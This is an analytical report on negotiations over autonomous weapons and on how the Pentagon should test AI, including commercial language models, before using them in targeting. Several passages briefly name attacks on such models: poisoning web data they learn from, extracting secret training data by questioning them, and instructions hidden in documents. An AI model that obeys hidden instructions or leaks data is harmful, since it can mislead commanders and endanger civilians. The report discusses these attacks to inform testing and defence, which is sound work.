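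Russia wanted to delete the clause, arguing that it was superfluous because the ordinary duty of review already covers such changes, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the group's last session. Pakistan, though not bound by Article 36, wanted to keep the clause and argued that it matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon.

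The adopted report omits the clause. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, France lists reviews of modified systems among the subjects missing from the report. The US delegate says the group did not have enough time to agree on them. Parties to the Protocol may still have to review a modified weapon under Article 36, as Russia argued, but each will decide for itself when a change is large enough to require a review.

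A weapon that keeps learning during its mission poses an even harder problem, because the version that attacks may never have been tested or reviewed. The 2025 draft would have kept such a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human involvement. France also listed such limits as missing. Armed forces can avoid most of the problem by freezing the model while it is in service and testing each retrained version before installing it.

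Article 36 covers a "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, so a state could decide that a targeting platform such as Maven needs a review, or that it is only office software. The definition that the GGE adopted in September 2026 may blur this boundary. Weapons and other technology now only have to be "operating together" to count as one system, whereas earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording is looser. A sensor or analysis program might count as part of a weapon merely because it can feed it information, and could then need an Article 36 review. The group's chair thought that the two phrases meant the same thing.

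The definition applies only to systems that can attack without human intervention. If Maven sent its list of targets straight to a drone, it could be part of an autonomous weapon. If an officer approves each target, Maven probably falls outside the definition, even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on each one.

Outsiders seldom learn the result of a review, because Article 36 does not oblige states to publish it. The United States and India both support voluntary exchanges about national practice. Turkey said that nothing in the GGE's report should require states to share source code or training data, according to another United Nations transcript. Without sharing either, a state could still disclose that it had reviewed a weapon, who conducted the review and whether they had seen results from realistic tests. If it doesn't disclose at least this, other states can't tell whether the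 review was careful or only a formality.

### What the Geneva experts agreed

The GGE works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report with a set of elements for a possible instrument.

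The radar-hunting drone fits the report's definition. The chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It therefore includes a drone that can kill a radar's crew, even if the drone is used only against unoccupied equipment. A weapon doesn't count as autonomous if people have chosen a specific group of targets for it, such as a particular formation, but it does if it selects its own targets within a class. Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction.

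States changed much of the rest during the last nine months.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | States "should" conduct reviews | Became a "must", which Turkey accepted only as far as each state's existing duties go |
| Testing | States should test, including with realistic simulations | Technical details of tests left out, according to France |
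| Predictability | Commanders should be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects | A July draft also required predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems, and Russia objected |
| Human involvement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", which people may exercise directly or indirectly |
| Modified weapons | Review after significant changes | Left out |

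The chair said that states had changed the language on testing to limit it to simulations and prevent any battleground from becoming a testing ground. That would conflict with Ukraine's practice of inviting companies to try new weapons at the front. Read literally, the new language would also exclude live trials on a test range, which the chair probably did not intend. The chair also wanted to avoid disputes about what counts as a "realistic" simulation, but Australia asked for the word to be restored, according to another United Nations transcript. Australia had the better case, since an unrealistic simulation can hide faults. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots cautioned against relying on simulations even with that word included.

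Pakistan gave the clearest defence of the July draft's four terms. It argued that a commander can judge whether an attack will be lawful only if the system's behaviour can be anticipated (predictability) and stays consistent (reliability). Investigators, it said, can establish who was responsible afterwards only if they can reconstruct what the system did and why (traceability and explainability). Russia replied that nobody had defined the terms or shown how to apply them, and offered to work on definitions.

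Russia has a point about explainability. Testers can count how often a classifier is right, but there is no agreed measure of how well anyone can explain its choices. Reliability is much easier to define for a stated use, so the difficulty with explainability is a weak reason to object to all four terms. The chair did not mention the four terms in his summary of the adopted report. He said the report's safeguards rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

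The text on human involvement doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Turkey said it should not be read as requiring constant direct control. As under Directive 3000.09, an operator who only sets the drone's limits before launch could claim to exercise control, though here it would be indirect. The strength of that claim depends on the evidence that the drone stays within those limits.

Supporters of a treaty had mixed feelings about the result. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

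### Limits the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes them as unpredictable weapons, whose operators can't foresee the result of using force, and weapons that target people.

The first ban is close to existing law, which already forbids weapons that troops can't direct at a military target. The United States argued against a similar clause in the GGE's text, saying it was unclear and duplicated other rules. A separate ban could still help testers, because it would oblige a state to show that it can anticipate a weapon's effects. The ban would need some standard for how much evidence is enough, since no set of tests makes a machine-learning system completely predictable.

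The second ban would go further than existing law. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that in realistic combat an autonomous weapon aimed at people would carry a significant risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A classifier might learn to recognise a rifle and a uniform, but a soldier who is about to surrender may still have both. The ban would not cover the radar-hunting drone, even though it can kill a radar's crew, because its target profile is a signal, not a person.

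For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target only while it carries troops, and a weapon that selected it then may not detect that it has returned to civilian use. States removed a similar limit from the GGE's text. Such a limit would make testing easier, because testers can measure whether a classifier recognises a launcher but can hardly test whether it correctly identifies what a bus is being used for. It would not help when the classifier mistakes a bus for a launcher.

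### The November 2026 review conference

Support for negotiations grew before the conference. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the GGE's draft, and a year later more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

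The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented one. The parties told the GGE to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the draft is finished. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

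The new mandate is stronger than the previous one, which required only elements of an instrument. It also allows any state that opposes a treaty to take part in two years of drafting and then refuse to make the text binding.

| State | Position in the autumn of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others | Negotiate a binding protocol |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments |
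| France | Ready to negotiate, but willing to accept a weaker mandate |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support; no call for a treaty in September |
| China | More rules through consensus; no stated preference on legal form in September |
| India | Further structured discussion, without hindering legitimate research |
| United States | Clarify existing law and agree voluntary norms |
| Turkey | No binding instrument |
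| Russia | Existing law is enough, and states should choose their own forms of control |

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. A drone that recognises a launcher better than a frightened soldier might kill fewer civilians, but Russia would need to show test results for particular weapons, and it publishes almost none. India is concerned that rules could stigmatise a technology and ignore the different security problems states face. The United States emphasised that work on how existing law applies is unfinished, and suggested a mandate of several years with expert subgroups.

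Austria responded to the general case for waiting by saying that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. It also warned that states could undermine the law if each interprets it for itself. Agreement that existing law applies does not solve this problem, because two states can both accept the duty to verify targets, yet one may require an independent field trial while the other is satisfied with the manufacturer's simulation.

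Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither of those treaties. South Africa wants a binding instrument but warned against leaving the CCW, because separate talks could deepen divisions. A treaty made without the main producers of autonomous weapons could still influence what their allies buy, but it would not require those producers to test their weapons.

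### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons don't bind states, but no state can veto them, so the votes show how isolated the opponents are. The ICRC noted that 164 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee had supported the first resolution, which Austria and others tabled.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
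| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third, which referred to future negotiations. The 2025 vote count is the latest confirmed one. A vote in favor doesn't always mean support for a treaty, since some states that backed the resolutions were content with more discussion.

### Voluntary declarations

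The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. It covers all military AI, including software that only recommends targets. States that endorse it agree that their systems should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing within their specific, well-defined uses" throughout each system's life. If a system keeps learning or updating, states should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. They should also train users of military AI to avoid automation bias.

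The words "well-defined uses" are valuable because they rule out approving a language model for targeting based on its performance on paperwork. They are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's demand for contracts that allow any lawful use, unless the Pentagon sets narrower limits itself. The declaration sets no minimum test scores and provides for no inspections or penalties. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain, France and Japan, but not China, Russia or India.

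A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain has produced similar texts. The ICRC noted that the Netherlands and South Korea convened the first summit.

| Summit | Who endorsed its text | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which was not invited |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
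| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, including Britain, France and Germany | The United States and China |

The A Coruña text contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessments and robust testing. It also encourages states to share information about their national oversight where security allows. These commitments are modest, so strict new duties alone can't explain the loss of American support.

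Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters at A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would like responsible limits but fears falling behind rivals that ignore them. The comparison fits a ban on a useful weapon better than it fits testing, because testing also benefits the army that does it. Testing drones takes some time, but it may reveal before battle that they attack the army's own radars.

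## What do independent experts recommend, and where do they disagree?

Most independent experts want the Pentagon to test general-purpose models more thoroughly before it uses them in targeting, and hardly any want it to stop buying AI. They disagree about whether commercial models should be used in targeting at all, how much new laws would achieve, and who could check systems that are both military secrets and trade secrets. Some also think slow approval has itself become dangerous.

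### Keep commercial models out of targeting

The AI Now Institute makes the most restrictive proposal. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and West (2024) conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial foundation models (general-purpose models). Enemies can also buy or download many of these models, and could use the personal information in them for targeting. A commercial model also gives an enemy more ways to attack the military systems connected to it. For example, an enemy could poison the public web pages the model learns from, which would be much easier than tampering with images that an army collected itself.

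Heidy Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that commercial models are a much greater safety and security threat than models built for military use. She doesn't think limiting commercial models to experiments or office work removes the danger. If an army trains a model further on secret data, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data by questioning the model. Small errors in routine paperwork can also accumulate and end up in an intelligence assessment.

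Building a model for military use doesn't make it accurate. Maven's older image-recognition software was built for the military and still did much worse than human analysts. An army that gave up commercial models would also lose abilities that few military programmes could reproduce, such as comparing thousands of reports in several languages. Michael Horowitz raised a similar concern about the Anthropic dispute. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Nguyen, he asked how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

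Part of the technical case for exclusion is also out of date. Khlaaf and West (2025) argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the networks behind these models can't solve tasks outside their training data. That claim is too strong for the models of late 2026. Their security argument holds up better, because a more capable model can still contain a hidden fault.

Experts disagree less about weapons that choose their own targets. Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models in autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon wasn't using them that way. The harder question is whether language models should help draw up target lists, which they already do. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey think the companies' public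 promises distract from this question. In *Testing the Limits* (2026), they write that the companies' "red lines" set "a remarkably low bar" because these concentrate on extreme cases.

### Adopt quickly, but pay for testing

Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security reviews, which decide whether software would endanger the network it runs on. They would give frequently updated models provisional security approval and then monitor them continuously. They would not relax capability evaluations, which find out whether software does what the vendor promises and how it fails. In their view, a model whose accuracy has never been demonstrated against human analysts has "no business in a targeting cell".

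Under their plan, independent testers would compare each new version's performance with that of analysts on secret operational data. They would also try to make the model invent facts or obey instructions hidden in a document, and measure how carefully officers check its answers when working at wartime speed. The plan would also have Hegseth make testing staff, computing power and data an official priority project. If that did not produce results within two years, he would ask Congress for dedicated money.

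The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes much less, an extra $10 million on top of a $10 million budget for testing and research. It also recommends keeping all results in a central repository so that officials could see whether a new version had got worse. The extra money looks like too little. If eight vendors each released four versions a year, it would come to about $312,000 per version, and the memo notes that benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions.

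The memo and Josh Wallin of CNAS draw on a DARPA programme that taught software to dogfight. Wallin described it at a launch event covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The software easily beat a human pilot in simulation, but in a real aircraft the safety pilots kept switching it off when it tried the unusual manoeuvres that had excited its developers. The memo says the pilots often did this too early. But they had little way to tell a clever manoeuvre from a fault, and Wallin concludes that developers should involve operators long before operational testing.

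Under a policy of "adopt quickly and fund testing", the adoption may happen without the testing. Kane and Chaudhry report that a new engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance. They also say that the Pentagon has missed the deadlines for all three bodies that Congress authorised in the 2026 defence act to help close these gaps, including a testing sandbox and an evaluation team. They propose making the capability evaluation a condition of using a model in targeting, so that a shortage of testers delays the model. This works only if commanders can't waive the condition when they are in a hurry.

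### How much harm does delay do?

War on the Rocks (2025) argued that a purchasing process lasting years can't keep up with current technology, and that testing has to become faster too. Kane and Chaudhry write that the security review can take 12 to 18 months. In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported getting through it in less than six months. If a vendor releases a new version every three months, a model approved after 15 months is five versions behind.

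Jack Shanahan, the retired general, said at the CNAS event that an enemy will corrupt a system that nobody updates, and "it'll be worse than not having AI in the first place". He expects some wartime updates to come within hours or days, and suggested training people in combat units to test them instead of sending each one to a central test facility. Wallin worries that the Pentagon will get "bogged down in process" if it tests software for personnel records by the same criteria as weapons.

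Waiting to field equipment can also be deadly. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently asked for more than 1,000 mine-resistant vehicles, but the Pentagon didn't buy them in large numbers until 2007. In the meantime, roadside bombs killed many troops in lighter vehicles. Testing was not the main cause of the delay, and the Pentagon later tested the vehicles while factories were already building them. Testing during production is riskier for targeting software, because a strike on the wrong building may look like a success until someone investigates, whereas engineers can see whether a truck has survived a blast.

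Shanahan called it "risky" to field AI as fast as possible for fear of losing to China, because systems would fail in battle. He told DefenseScoop that he was all for officers experimenting with commercial models, but that operational use requires confidence based on both the companies' test results and the government's own. The Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* warns that cutting test requirements would also make it harder to learn whether contractors' promises are feasible.

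An invented example shows when it is worth waiting to test a tool. Suppose analysts working alone cause 20 mistaken strikes a month, and that a good tool would reduce that to 10 while a bad one would raise it to 50. A three-month test can show whether the tool is good or bad. Without the test, commanders would notice a bad tool after three months of use and withdraw it. Fielding the tool immediately would therefore prevent 30 mistakes if it is good and cause 90 extra ones if it is bad, which reduces the expected number of mistakes only if the chance that it is good is above 75 per cent.

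| Length of the test | Time to notice a bad tool in use | Chance of a good tool needed to justify skipping the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 90% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 75% |
| 3 months | 1 month | 50% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 43% |

The case for skipping tests is therefore stronger when the tests take a long time, but weaker when faults are slow to be detected. The example doesn't count the launchers that each option would miss, and including them could change the answer for an army under attack. It also assumes that somebody eventually notices a bad tool, which is optimistic if nobody checks the strikes afterwards.

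### Put limits and tests into law

In October 2026 Allison McManus asked Congress to include robust safeguards in the 2027 defence act (Center for American Progress, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Several former officials want the same. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy director, signed a letter asking Congress to keep the final decision on lethal force with people. Carson's group also wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster where it helps. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, thinks Congress should set the limits because the Anthropic dispute left open who has the authority to set them.

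A statute is harder to undo than a policy, as the end of the 2024 White House framework showed. It can also ban some uses of AI regardless of how well they test. Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some command decisions are too risky for machines whatever the merits of AI, and the bill would ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons. It would also ban autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgment. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the defense secretary could waive that second ban in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the system's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. This is one of the few measurable standards for passing a test in this debate. Another bill, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require tests with a realistic number of civilians present.

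Just Security points out that the bans would leave out most of the software that helps develop targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that this matters because planners now ask software to decide what to attack, which weapons to use and how to carry out the attack. The House committee's proposal would cover such software by extending Directive 3000.09.

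Michael Klare, an arms control scholar, supports strict limits but conceded in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* that the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict would rather have Congress vote to allow a high-risk system than let the president waive the rules. A required vote would be a strong check on a new weapon, but Congress couldn't vote on every retrained model.

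Passing a law also doesn't provide the people to do the testing. LawAI notes that the 2026 act gave a new AI steering committee no dedicated staff or budget. An even milder bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but its guidance for them would be voluntary (Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

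### Require a written safety argument

Khlaaf and West want the military to keep using the methods that engineers developed for nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous technology. One is the safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Regulators can base their approval on this argument.

For a model that ranks targets, the main claim might be that at most one in 100 targets reaching a commander in a named region is civilian. That claim would need support from separate claims about the model's accuracy, the age of its records and the share of its mistakes that analysts catch. An outside reviewer would look for reasons each claim could be false. For example, the claim that analysts catch the model's mistakes is weak if they see only the model's own summary of the evidence.

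Khlaaf and West think that using general benchmarks for AI is like certifying vehicles in general, whereas aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. In a September 2026 article in *Nature*, summarised by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as companies in high-risk industries such as aviation and banking do.

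Someone first has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, suggested that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the accepted risks of everyday life. Khlaaf and West emphasise that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risks, while elected institutions decide which to accept. Engineers can then set a target for each safeguard, often as a safety integrity level (SIL). The last column below applies the formula for failure-free trials to the upper end of each range.

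| Level | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed | Failure-free trials needed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1–1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 29,956 |

By this standard, human review is a weak safeguard. Reviewers who reject 45 of 50 planted mistakes fail 10 per cent of the time, which only just meets the standard's lowest level.

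A safety case can itself be flawed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people involved had already assumed the aircraft was safe. Khlaaf and West respond to the criticism that safety cases invite confirmation bias by pointing to "defeaters", specific reasons for doubt that whoever writes the case must state and rebut. Defeaters help only if the outside reviewers are willing to reject the case.

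The comparison with civil aviation also tends to hide the danger of withdrawing a military system. A regulator can keep passengers safe by grounding an airliner until its maker fixes it, but an army that withdraws its targeting software still faces fire from enemy launchers. Khlaaf and West also acknowledge that agreeing on acceptable risks can take years or decades. An army could start with provisional limits for its most dangerous uses of AI, but those would have less public legitimacy than limits that legislators had debated.

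### What the experts would need to find out

Much of the disagreement comes from missing information about how often these systems fail, which leaves both optimists and pessimists guessing. In September 2026, CNN's sources said that AI had almost led US forces to attack a Chinese ship that they believed was carrying nuclear weapon components (Campbell 2026, *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*). Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that the technology world was ignoring the incident in favour of imaginary disasters. One near miss, reported by anonymous sources, shows how serious a failure could be but not how common failures are. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody can state how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.

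They also disagree about how much commercial testing reveals about performance in war. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* found that studies benchmarking language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2 per cent concerned defence, and most of those covered cyberattacks and biosecurity. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that success in commerce may be a poor guide to combat, because AI learns from many examples, while wars are rare and unpredictable. Shoker and Dorsey add that companies test models in static conditions, without tired officers, a chain of command or a deadline. Shanahan still counts the companies' results as part of the evidence. That seems right for a weakness such as obeying instructions hidden in a document, which a model is likely to keep in military use. But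 commercial results can't show how well a model ranks targets when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

Independent testers may be unable to get the evidence they need, because companies keep details of their models secret and the military keeps secret how it uses them. Kane and Chaudhry suggest using MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as testers, since both already evaluate classified systems. Both institutions depend heavily on Pentagon money, so Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund the work and require reports on the results. Access to a classified network would still not give testers the weights of a commercial model.

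Shoker and Dorsey want enough openness for the public to scrutinise the results, and they want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. As an example of a claim that outsiders can't check, they cite the Pentagon's report that AI tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. That figure doesn't show whether the answers were right.

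### A model that ranks targets

The proposals would lead to different decisions if a headquarters wanted a commercial language model to rank 1,000 possible targets, with an officer approving each strike.

| Proposal | Could the headquarters use the model? | What would have to happen first? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep commercial models out | No | The army would need a separate military model, and would have to test that too |
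| Adopt quickly, with funded testing | Yes, after a capability evaluation | Testers compare it with analysts on secret data, attack it and measure how well officers check it |
| Ban three uses by law, as in Slotkin's bill | Probably | Nothing new, because an officer approves each strike |
| Extend weapons rules to targeting software | Yes, within those rules | Tests, training and records, depending on the final wording |
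| Require a safety case | Only in the conditions it covers | Outside reviewers accept the evidence for a stated limit on mistakes |

The standard used to judge military AI could matter as much as the choice of proposal. Kane and Chaudhry would measure the model against human analysts, and Slotkin's waiver uses a similar standard for weapons. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than humans do.

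For example, the analysts' list might contain 50 wrong targets, spread across farms, warehouses and empty buildings, while the model's list contains 40, including 30 clinics that an old database labels as barracks. The model would pass a simple comparison with the analysts because its error rate is lower, but it would fail a safety case that set a separate limit for medical buildings. Testers could correct the database and run the model again only if they had counted the clinics separately.
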